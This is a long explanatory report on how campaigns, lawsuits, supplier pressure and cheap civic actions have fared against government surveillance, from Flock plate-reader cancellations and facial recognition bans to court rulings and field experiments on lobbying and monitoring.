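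A win in Los Angeles was reversed within a month. On 6 October the city council voted 10–4 to send a $235 million Axon contract back to the police commission, as Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's $235-million deal with license plate reader company put on hold* (2026) reports. Three weeks later opponents tried to send back the streetlight trial as well, but they didn't get the ten votes they again needed. Los Angeles Times' *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* (2026) reports that Axon had by then secured the larger contract too.

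Most governments that gave up Flock seem not to have replaced it straight away, since the Institute for Justice's count of 284 cancellations excludes cities that switched to another company's plate readers. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found a handful of switches by August, and there have been more since. A stock analyst told the *Los Angeles Times* that Axon was benefiting only slightly, because the backlash had spread to plate readers in general. But the cities known to have switched include some of the largest, so switching affects a larger share of people than of contracts. Some small towns may also buy new readers once the argument has died down.

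A system that replaces Flock's isn't always equivalent to it. Flock's national search lets one officer follow a driver across the country, and a city that keeps its own data for two weeks adds much less to that power, even with the same number of cameras. The ACLU, however, warns that Axon and Motorola are pursuing business models similar to Flock's. If Axon later links its customers together, the difference could disappear.

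The campaign may have achieved more through Flock's concessions than through cancellations. Flock said it had ended its trials with two federal agencies and would no longer give federal agencies access to its national search. In 2026 it announced that it would cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. These changes apply to the 95% of communities that stayed. But they are voluntary, and ending direct federal access doesn't stop local officers from running searches for immigration agents, as they have been doing.

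Cancellations can also spread. Richmond, Virginia, said in October that it would let its contract expire because the tool was "less useful" now that other governments had left. Neighbouring Henrico County had voted to leave the same month. Each departure makes the network a little less valuable to nearby cities, so local campaigns have some influence beyond their own borders.

### City bans on facial recognition

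In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. More than a dozen cities and counties followed, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. These bans were stronger wins than most of the Flock cancellations because they covered the technology regardless of who sold it. Most are still in force.

Police got around some of the bans by asking other agencies to run face searches for them. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco had done this at least five times since the city's ban, and officers in Austin, Texas, at least 13 times. The Milwaukee police had done the same. But five known searches in five years is very few for a large city, so San Francisco's ban probably still prevented most of the searches its police would otherwise have run.

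Other bans ended altogether. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition unless lawmakers specifically authorised it, but a year later it permitted the technology again, with conditions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then retreated from the ban during a surge in murders by passing the July 2022 ordinance under which the police came to rely on a private camera network. California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the beginning of 2023 after legislators failed to renew it.

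Fear of crime explains much of this. The early bans passed when crime was low or when protests over police violence had put the police on the defensive. Campaigners later had to defend those bans in less favorable conditions, with fewer people taking part.

### The European campaign

In late 2020 a coalition led by European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights organisations, launched Reclaim Your Face to stop biometric mass surveillance across the European Union. Biometric systems identify people by features such as their faces or the way they walk. The coalition used a procedure that obliges the European Commission to consider a proposal if a million citizens sign it, but it collected fewer than 100,000 signatures.

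The campaign failed by that measure but did much better with institutions. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban in June 2021. Two years later the European Parliament voted for an AI Act that would have outlawed "real-time" biometric identification in public places, with no exception for the police. National governments, which also had to agree to the law, insisted on exceptions and got them in December 2023.

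The final Act bans police from using these systems live in public, except for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must first pass its own law to allow any of this. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The rules took effect in February 2025.

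The Act has other gaps besides its exceptions. Police who search recorded footage instead of live video face looser rules and no general ban, which matters because governments often identify protesters after a protest. The Act also doesn't apply to national security. Campaigners fear that once a city has installed cameras for the permitted purposes, officers will find it easy to use them for others.

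Still, this prohibition is probably a bigger win than any in an American city, because it covers 27 countries and every supplier, and no single police chief or mayor can repeal it. Enforcement is the weak point. A few weeks after the prohibition took effect, Hungary passed a law on identifying people at banned marches, which campaign groups argued broke the Act.

### Pressure through the supplier

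Governments buy most of their AI from companies, and those companies depend on a small number of skilled employees. These employees can therefore sometimes refuse to help, as soldiers or officials might have done.

In 2018, Google employees campaigned against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter asking Google to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted international norms.

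The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, a limit the Pentagon raised to about $1.3 billion a year later. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. Its staff had kept one of the world's strongest AI companies out of this work for almost seven years, which may have slowed the work but didn't stop the Pentagon from getting its system.

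A campaign by current and former Microsoft employees against the company's work for the Israeli military relied on journalism. In August 2025, after the campaign had begun, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence to support parts of the report and cut the unit off from some storage and AI services.

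That was the first known case of a large American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. But Microsoft kept its other contracts with the military. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's servers, so the surveillance probably continued.

Both protests were risky for the people involved. Google didn't fire the 2018 signatories, but in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a different Israeli contract. Microsoft fired several protesters in 2025. An outsider can file a records request without that risk.

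The third dispute began with the company itself. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and said that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. That makes a private veto over the military an odd way to protect democracy, even if it sometimes works.

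On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. After a public backlash, OpenAI added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Critics doubted the wording would constrain the department much, since the agreement still relied on existing law. Still, this time the pressure affected the replacement supplier, which didn't happen with Palantir or Amazon.

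Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so the company remained excluded from defence contracts while the litigation continued. By May the department had signed agreements with several other suppliers, including Google.

The order gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which shows that the department couldn't replace it immediately. The supplier therefore had enough leverage to inconvenience the government and start a national argument, but not enough to make the government accept the limits, because several companies sell similar models.

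### Which wins lasted

Governments could most easily switch vendors when a decision named a specific company. Flock's critics in Reno and Fresno had objected to plate readers in general, but much of the evidence that persuaded officials to cancel concerned Flock's broken promises. That evidence also helped Axon sell its readers as a replacement, because Axon could promise better controls. Delaware Public Media's *Dover distancing from Flock, moving to Axon for license plate reading cameras* (2026) quotes Dover's mayor making nearly the same point.

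Some councils prevented this. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon cameras when it cancelled Flock's, and Albany, California, turned down Motorola's. Santa Ana voted 6–0 to end its contracts with both Flock and Motorola. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from deploying new ones without the council's approval. A future council can undo that, but only in public.

How long a decision lasts also depends on who can reverse it. A police chief can quickly lift his own ban, and Google could drop its principles without outside approval. San Francisco's ordinance has lasted more than seven years, partly because repealing it would take a public vote. But Virginia's statute lasted only a year, so a law doesn't guarantee much when the majority behind it changes.

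How much police want a tool may matter as much as the form of the rule. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". A win like that should last, because nobody is working to reverse it, but it removes little power. Where police value the tool, as in Los Angeles, they return with another supplier, and campaigners have to defeat each new attempt. Most of the Flock cancellations are less than a year old, which is too recent to show whether police will seek a replacement.

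Limits on data may hold up better than limits on suppliers. New Hampshire requires police to delete license plate records within three minutes unless they're connected to a crime. Officers can still get an alert when a stolen car passes a camera, which is much of what police say they need the cameras for. But they can't look up where everyone else drove last week, whichever company supplies the cameras.

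## What do lawsuits achieve, and how fast?

New Hampshire needed a majority in its legislature to limit how long police can keep plate records. One person can ask a court for a similar limit, and a judge has to answer, whereas a council can ignore a full room. Opening a case in a US federal court costs $405. The suit then has to get through five stages, and the government can defeat it or wear it down at any of them:

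1. Standing: the people suing must show that the government has harmed them or is about to, and that a court order would help. General worry about a policy isn't enough.
2. Interim order: a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which stops the government's conduct while the case continues, if the people suing will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.
3. Judgment: the judge decides whether the government broke the law.
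4. Remedy: the judge decides what the government must do about it, such as delete data or withdraw a policy.
5. Compliance: officials obey, appeal, stall or find another way to do the same thing.

The Supreme Court weakened interim orders in June 2025. In a dispute over birthright citizenship, it ruled that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than necessary to protect the people who sued. It left open whether a judge can still cancel an agency's whole policy.

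### Twenty months over personnel records

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025 to modernise the government's technology. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on tens of millions of past, current and prospective federal employees. By 6 March, OPM had given 20 people from DOGE access to at least 14 of its systems, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Nearly all 20 people had administrators' powers, and some career administrators temporarily lost theirs.

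These were ordinary databases, but a handful of newcomers had taken control of records that a larger permanent staff used to guard. Agencies are also increasingly using AI and related systems to connect records they once stored separately, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*.

Federal workers and their unions, with EFF among their lawyers, sued in February 2025. Judge Denise Cote issued a preliminary injunction in June, and on 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully. The evidence included testimony from Gregory Hogan, OPM's former chief information officer, that OPM had granted some access in case DOGE needed it later and that it could approve a new request within minutes. There was therefore little reason to grant access in advance. One senior adviser finished his required security training in April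 2026, more than nine months after his access had ended.

By the time of the ruling, many of the DOGE staff had left, OPM had withdrawn their access, and the temporary DOGE organisation had expired, so the government argued there was nothing left to decide. Cote disagreed, because a permanent U.S. DOGE Service still exists and OPM still defended what it had done. She also thought OPM's reforms had followed the lawsuit's deadlines, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. She has not yet chosen a remedy. The workers want her to order the deletion of any data DOGE extracted.

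The suit came too late to prevent the access, because OPM opened its systems in under seven weeks and the injunction took four months. OPM found no sign that DOGE staff had copied the workers' data to outside systems, which is reassuring, although OPM was investigating itself. The suit did bring out emails, access logs and testimony that a records request might never have produced. And if OPM timed its reforms to suit the court, as Cote suspected, the lawsuit probably caused them.

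Other DOGE cases went worse for the plaintiffs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, helped file a similar suit in Virginia in the same month as the workers filed theirs. FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access* reports that the judge took until 2026 to reject the government's motion to dismiss it. In Maryland, a judge blocked DOGE from Social Security records in the spring of 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted the block that June while the case continued.

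### Who can sue over secret surveillance?

The federal workers knew that OPM held their records and that DOGE had access to them, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know that the government has their information. In July 2008, a new law let the US government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and Amnesty International sued the same day, along with other groups, lawyers and journalists. They spoke to people abroad whom the government would likely want to monitor, and some had begun flying overseas to meet sources because they no longer trusted the phone.

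In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenging a US surveillance law had no standing to sue. They couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications, or that interception was "certainly impending". Paying for flights to talk to people in person and avoid surveillance didn't give them standing either, because people can't create a right to sue by spending money on a fear they can't prove. No judge in the case decided whether the surveillance was legal.

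Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about several programmes. One document was a court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records in bulk. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it had standing, and it sued within a week. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection was illegal, and Congress voted to end it the following month. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, brought a new suit against the programme at issue in *Clapper*, but the government argued that defending itself would expose state secrets, and the suit ended in 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

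The ACLU's case depended on an insider with a conscience, and a surveillance programme run largely by AI would have fewer such people. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that intelligence agencies' use of language models is already eroding the rules that protect Americans. If an agency uses a model to read someone's messages, that person is no better able to prove it than Amnesty was.

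The European Court of Human Rights is more generous about who can sue. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a journalist challenge Russia's phone-interception system without proving that anyone had listened to his calls, because Russian courts offered no real way to find out. He won, but within two weeks Russia passed a law that allowed its Constitutional Court to declare the European court's judgments unenforceable.

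### Fear as an injury

The three unions suing the Departments of State and Homeland Security have found a way around part of the problem by claiming harm to themselves as well as to the people whose posts the government reads. The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers filed the case in October 2025. According to EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), the departments use AI and other automated tools to monitor what noncitizens living lawfully in the country say online. When EFF (2025) announced the suit, it described members too frightened to speak and unions that found it harder to associate with members and recruits.

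Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to proceed on 1 October 2026, finding that immigration law didn't bar the suit because it doesn't challenge any individual's deportation (Clough, 2026, *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*). A federal case can't continue without standing, so the unions' account of the harm must have been enough at this stage. They still have to prove that harm, and it took them almost a year to get this far.

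A coalition of technology researchers has got further in court with a similar argument. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people whose work it considered censorship, including content moderation on social media. Some noncitizen researchers then dropped or narrowed their projects, and others stopped speaking publicly. In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg found that this had injured the coalition itself and suspended the policy (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026, *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*). The government had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations, so the danger was much less speculative than in *Clapper*.

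Officials who use surveillance to frighten people have to let them know about it, which gives those people grounds to sue. But officials can keep the surveillance secret if they only want to find organisers early. An organiser they arrest can go to court, though he may never learn that software picked him out.

### Judges disagree about licence plates

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private affairs. Judges disagree about whether looking up a car's past movements counts as a search.

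| Court and date | Dispute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk, Virginia, January 2026 | Two residents sued over nearly 200 cameras whose photos the city keeps for 21 days | No search, so no warrant needed |
| California, reported October 2026 | Two non-profits sued over nearly 500 cameras in San Jose | Case dismissed |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | A defendant objected to a deputy's search of plate records | Warrant needed, evidence thrown out |
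| Alabama, November 2026 | A defendant objected to police use of plate records | No violation, evidence allowed |

An Oklahoma deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and got more than fifty sightings of it in several states over a month. Judge Sara Hill called this kind of system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis saw only snapshots of a car on public roads. According to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, he rejected Hill's concern about what plate readers might become because he had to rule on the facts as they are.

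Lewis's approach is normal for a judge, but it lets a network grow large before a court objects. Judge Mark Davis acknowledged this when he ruled for Norfolk, noting other judges' warnings that the balance could shift against the cameras as the technology develops, as WTKR's *Federal judge sides with city of Norfolk in Flock camera lawsuit* reports.

Both sides say the courts are with them. Flock Safety's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026) counts more than 30 courts that ruled the use of plate readers wasn't a search. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, puts more weight on recent decisions. He may be right about where the courts are heading, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search when they ask a company for the locations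 of all the phones near a crime, even if the request covers only a short period. The case didn't involve plate readers, and a plate, unlike a phone's location, is visible to anyone on the street. But Davis ruled before *Chatrie*, and the appeals court reviewing his decision will have to take it into account. That court's ruling will matter more than any count of trial courts, because trial judges don't bind one another.

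Even a clear win can bring only a small remedy. Hill's ruling kept evidence out of one prosecution but left every camera running. Shelby Leighton, a lawyer who organised against Flock in Maine, similarly complained that courts often step in only after police have collected the data (Ludwig, 2026). Seven years after the 2019 robbery in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether that particular request had been lawful.

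### The phone-tower ruling

In a tower dump, phone companies give police the records of every phone that connected to certain towers at certain times. Software can then pick out the few phones that were near several crimes. In February 2025 federal investigators in Mississippi asked for warrants covering nine places where they thought gangs had committed crimes. Magistrate judge Andrew Harris refused, and refused a narrower set in June. On 5 August 2026 a more senior judge, Carlton Reeves, agreed, ruling that tower dumps are always unconstitutional. The records could cover tens of thousands of people, including some near hospitals, homes and places of worship, according to Law & Crime's *'Unfettered access into individuals' lives'*. Reeves accepted that his ruling might thwart some investigations.

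Normally only the government takes part when investigators apply for a warrant, since the people whose records they want don't know about it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2025) therefore joined the ACLU, EFF and Mississippi's public defender in asking to file a friend-of-the-court brief. Groups that do this don't need standing, and a brief costs far less than a lawsuit. But it is hard to credit the brief with the result, because Judge Harris had refused the first warrants before the groups filed anything, and he relied on a 2024 appeals court ruling against similar requests to Google.

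The government appealed in September. On 30 November, prosecutors asked to drop the appeal, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026) and RadarOnline's *Trump's DOJ Backs Down Over Cellphone Surveillance of Thousands of Americans* (2026). Neither outlet gives a reason for the request. Raw Story is openly partisan and RadarOnline is a tabloid, so their account needs confirmation from the court record.

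If the report is accurate, the privacy groups have won less than it seems. Reeves's ruling would stand, but no other judge has to follow it. Had the government appealed and lost, the decision would have bound federal courts in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. By not pursuing an appeal, prosecutors may lose one set of warrants but still be able to use the method everywhere else. The ACLU and EFF filed a brief on 3 November in a separate appeal, now under way in the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, according to *The Ninth Circuit appeal over a cell tower dump warrant* (2026).

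### What three European governments did after losing

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data on taxes, benefits, housing, debts and more to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Several civil society groups and two well-known writers sued in March 2018, and the country's largest union federation joined them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, because the government kept the risk model secret and nobody could check how it worked.

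The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. It was already preparing a broader law, which opponents called "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool data to fight fraud and organised crime. Parliament passed it in 2024, after amendments added safeguards. The groups ended one system and probably made its successor less secretive, but they didn't stop the government from linking people's records.

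Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident backed by the campaign group Liberty, sued South Wales Police in 2018 over live facial recognition. Police cameras had scanned the crowd while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest against an arms fair. The police had no record of his face because the system deleted the scans immediately, but they didn't dispute his right to sue. He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the force hadn't properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

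They also found that the scans were a proportionate intrusion, so the police could continue once they had fixed the rules. South Wales Police accepted the judgment, rewrote its policy, had the software tested and resumed using it. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50. Bridges may have made facial recognition fairer and easier for the police to defend, since they can now point to rules that meet the court's objections.

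Russia ignored the European Court of Human Rights' July 2023 judgment in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, the metro protester, and Moscow kept its cameras. The court had awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Under a 2022 law, Russia no longer carries out judgments that the court issued after 15 March 2022.

### Checking that officials obey

American officials rarely announce that they will ignore a court. A *Washington Post* analysis in July 2025 looked at 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration, and found accusations of defiance in 57. The accusations included outright disobedience, false statements to judges, missing evidence and attempts to work around orders. An accusation isn't proof, and officials presumably obeyed in many of the other cases. But courts normally take compliance for granted, so accusations in about a third of cases is a high rate.

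Data is especially hard to police, because a judge can't see whether someone has copied a file. In January 2026, government lawyers in the Social Security case corrected their earlier statements to the court and admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved. Cote acknowledged this limit in her OPM opinion, writing that "even the most rigorous procedures cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them".

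### Time and cost

| Case | Filed | First ruling against the government | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE and OPM records | February 2025 | Interim order after 4 months | Final ruling after 20 months, remedy undecided |
| SyRI | March 2018 | After 23 months | System ended, broader law passed in 2024 |
| Bridges | 2018 | After about 2 years | Police changed the rules and resumed |
| Glukhin | 2020 | After about 3 years | Russia ignored it |
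| Norfolk plate readers | October 2024 | None | Residents lost after 15 months and appealed |
| Unions and social media | October 2025 | None | Judge let the case proceed after nearly a year |

Courts can move faster when the facts are public. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to people from 75 countries. A judge cancelled the policy nationwide that August and set aside the refusals based on it, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Strikes Down 75-Country Immigrant Visa Ban*, an account by one of the law firms that won. The policy had nothing to do with AI, but the ruling shows how complete a remedy can be. The groups that sued had a written order to challenge that contradicted a statute. Groups challenging a surveillance system may first have to establish what the software does and whom it affects.

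Lawyers' time costs far more than the filing fee. If two lawyers spend half their time on a case for 20 months, at $150,000 a year each including overheads, their employer pays $250,000. That is at or above the upper limit for a small organisation, which may need a larger one to take the case. The people suing often pay nothing, because organisations such as the Institute for Justice and EFF represent them for free.

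A group that wins can sometimes make the government pay its legal fees, but in February 2025 the Supreme Court made this harder. Drivers in Virginia had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licences over unpaid court fines, and the state repealed the law before a final judgment. The court ruled in *Lackey v. Stinnie* that the drivers weren't entitled to fees, because they had never won a lasting order. A government that expects to lose can now avoid paying the other side's fees by repealing the law before a final judgment.

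## Do letters, monitoring and information campaigns work when they are tested?

A letter to a legislator costs far less than a lawsuit, and its effect is easier to measure because researchers can choose at random which legislators hear from their constituents, but cannot randomize court rulings. If the legislators who received letters vote differently from the others by more than chance would explain, the letters worked. Economists and political scientists have tested several kinds of cheap civic action this way.

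### Writing to legislators

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which of 120 state legislators the coalition's supporters would email. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by an education campaign group, reports a significant effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the effect at 20 percentage points after about three emails per legislator. Each legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may be a lot.

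*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested phone calls on 148 Michigan legislators considering an anti-bullying bill. A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill and offered to put them straight through to their legislator. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, adds that the number of calls, which ranged from 22 to 65, made no difference. He suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a few calls are enough.

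Both samples were small. Suppose the 120 legislators in Bergan's study formed two equal groups and split about evenly on the vote. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about 9 points, so an estimate of 20 would be consistent with a true effect from 2 to 38. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. If the true effect were 5 points, a study of this size would reach statistical significance only if chance raised its estimate to about 18.

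Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect in any of them. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in a Southern state face to face on bills. The legislators he briefed were no more likely to put their names to the bills (the estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly −5 to +3). In the other three, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed research to about 200 legislators in a Northern state and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone did, with or without the research, so these three experiments are weak evidence of how lobbying affects votes.

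The same veterans' briefing seemed to work better when a member of the legislature's staff gave it. Legislators backed 27% of the bills that the staffer covered, compared with 16% of bills in the control group. But by chance the staffer had covered more of the popular bills, and adjusting for this cut the gain to 4 points, which could easily be luck. Camp and his colleagues conclude that legislators trust neutral staff more than advocates, which is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly.

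These null results don't contradict Bergan's finding, because lobbyists briefed legislators on a policy, while constituents called to say what they wanted. Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of learning constituents' views more directly in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave the results for each district to a random half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

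### What would it take to change a result?

A changed vote matters only if the count is close. The Michigan bill passed by a wide margin, so the extra votes didn't decide it. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates the cost of changing a result by multiplying three numbers:

chance of changing the result per message = shift in each legislator's vote per message × number of legislators × chance that each extra vote changes the result

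If we assume smaller effects than the experiments found, the model gives a median of 17,000 messages for a bill in Michigan and 2.2 million for one in Congress. Counting volunteers' time as a cost, that comes to about $440,000 for Michigan and $58 million for Congress, with a 90% range of $4 million to $500 million for Congress.

The model treats every message as equally useful, but in Michigan the first 22 calls had as much effect as 65. If that holds elsewhere, a small campaign that reaches every legislator is better value than these averages suggest, and a huge campaign is worse value. The figure for Congress is mostly guesswork, since no experiment has tested how members vote after getting letters. It is the state estimate scaled up by population, then doubled because members of Congress hear from many more people.

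Bergan himself expects smaller effects on issues that are well known and divide the parties. In 2019 Britain's main campaign against Brexit ran an experiment on 119,362 supporters and asked some of them to write to their members of Parliament. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that the request affected how many people wrote. They measured how many people wrote, not whether the letters influenced members of Parliament, and Britain left the EU in January 2020.

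Campaigners' warnings can also discourage their own supporters from acting. 50CAN describes an experiment in which an environmental group emailed 101,451 people. Warnings that climate change threatened their health or food made readers more concerned, but 13% to 15% fewer of them signed a petition. Warnings about surveillance could have the same effect.

### How often does lobbying change policy?

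The broadest study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying and followed them for up to four years. Policy didn't change on about 60% of them, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. Knowing which side had more money helped little in predicting the winner, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. The side that wanted to keep existing policy had the advantage, because a proposal has to survive many stages and its opponents need to block it at only one.

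More recent work also suggests that legislators are hard to influence. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators with the results of referendums on the same 33 laws. Legislators sided with the majority in their districts 66% of the time, against about 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and neither competitive elections nor media attention reliably brought them closer to the public. Electing different legislators may therefore achieve more than writing to the current ones.

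Donors also find it easier to meet with senior officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman helped a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices for its local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told.

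### Watching officials

The economist Benjamin Olken compared two ways of stopping theft from road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. He told some villages in advance that government auditors would definitely check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the spending. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the work should have cost. Olken counted the difference between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money.

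His 2007 paper reports that the promise of an audit cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%. The invitations brought more villagers to the meetings but made little difference to total missing spending. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept officials from choosing who received one. The audits also led officials to give more of the project jobs to their relatives.

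Citizen monitoring at first looked much more effective in Uganda. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson worked with 50 rural clinics and their surrounding communities. In half of the communities, local organisations showed residents how their clinic was performing and helped them agree with the staff on improvements. Björkman and Svensson reported in 2009 that, after a year, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in these communities than in the others.

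Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan clinics. They found modest improvements in how staff treated patients, but no effect on child deaths or clinic use, and little sign that residents had put more pressure on staff. Child mortality in Uganda had fallen sharply between the two studies, so the programme may have had less to improve. But the first study was also small enough that its results could have been exaggerated, so the second deserves more weight.

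Volunteers may also stop monitoring if they see no response from the government. 50CAN summarises an experiment with 1,905 people whom researchers had recruited to report on public services. They kept reporting when they could see that the government was responding. Praise from local leaders and nomination by a neighbour didn't get them to send more reports.

### Telling voters

A group that can't punish officials itself might inform voters in the hope that they will. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated seven trials of this approach in six countries, including Mexico, Brazil and Uganda, and published the combined results in 2019. Before each election, researchers told randomly chosen voters how their politicians had performed. In the six completed trials, neither good news nor bad news had a detectable effect on whether people voted for the incumbent. The seventh trial, in India, was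 never completed. The teams had agreed in advance how to combine their data, so they couldn't select only the favorable results.

In the Brazilian trial, voters said in a survey that they would punish a mayor whose accounts the auditors had rejected. But those who received a flyer about their own mayor's rejected accounts didn't do so at the polls.

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found a better result in Brazil a decade earlier. The federal government audited towns chosen by lottery and published the findings. Voters punished corrupt mayors when the audit came out before the election, especially in towns with a local radio station. Radio reaches a whole town at once, so people know their neighbours have heard the same news. That may be why it worked better than flyers, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

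### Photographing the count

In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, officials posted a tally of the votes at each polling centre before sending the results on for totalling, so anyone who changed the numbers later would leave a mismatch. Michael Callen and James Long studied 471 polling centres. At about half of them, chosen at random, they delivered a letter on election day warning the manager that observers would photograph the tally and compare it with the official result.

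The letters cut theft or damage of election materials by about 60%, and votes for politically connected candidates fell by about 25%. Callen and Long, with two colleagues, then delivered similar letters at about a thousand polling stations in Uganda's 2011 election. More officials posted their tallies, as the law required, and the president's share of the vote fell at those stations, though he still won the election with 68%.

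Monitoring can also push cheating elsewhere. In Ghana, Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln randomly assigned observers to some voter registration centres. The observers reduced irregular registrations at the centres they visited, but some of the cheating seems to have shifted to centres nearby. When cheating moves this way, comparing only watched and unwatched places overstates how much monitoring reduces it.

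### What the successful actions have in common

In the clearest successes, officials expected to be found out and believed that this could hurt them. Village heads in Indonesia couldn't keep out the auditors, who reported to the government that had paid for the roads. In Afghanistan, officials couldn't alter photographs taken by strangers, and election authorities threw out about 1.3 million votes that year.

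The weaker programmes usually lacked one of these things. Ugandan villagers could complain about a nurse but had no say over her pay or job. The voters in Dunning's study had the power to remove a bad politician, but that power isn't enough if they don't use it.

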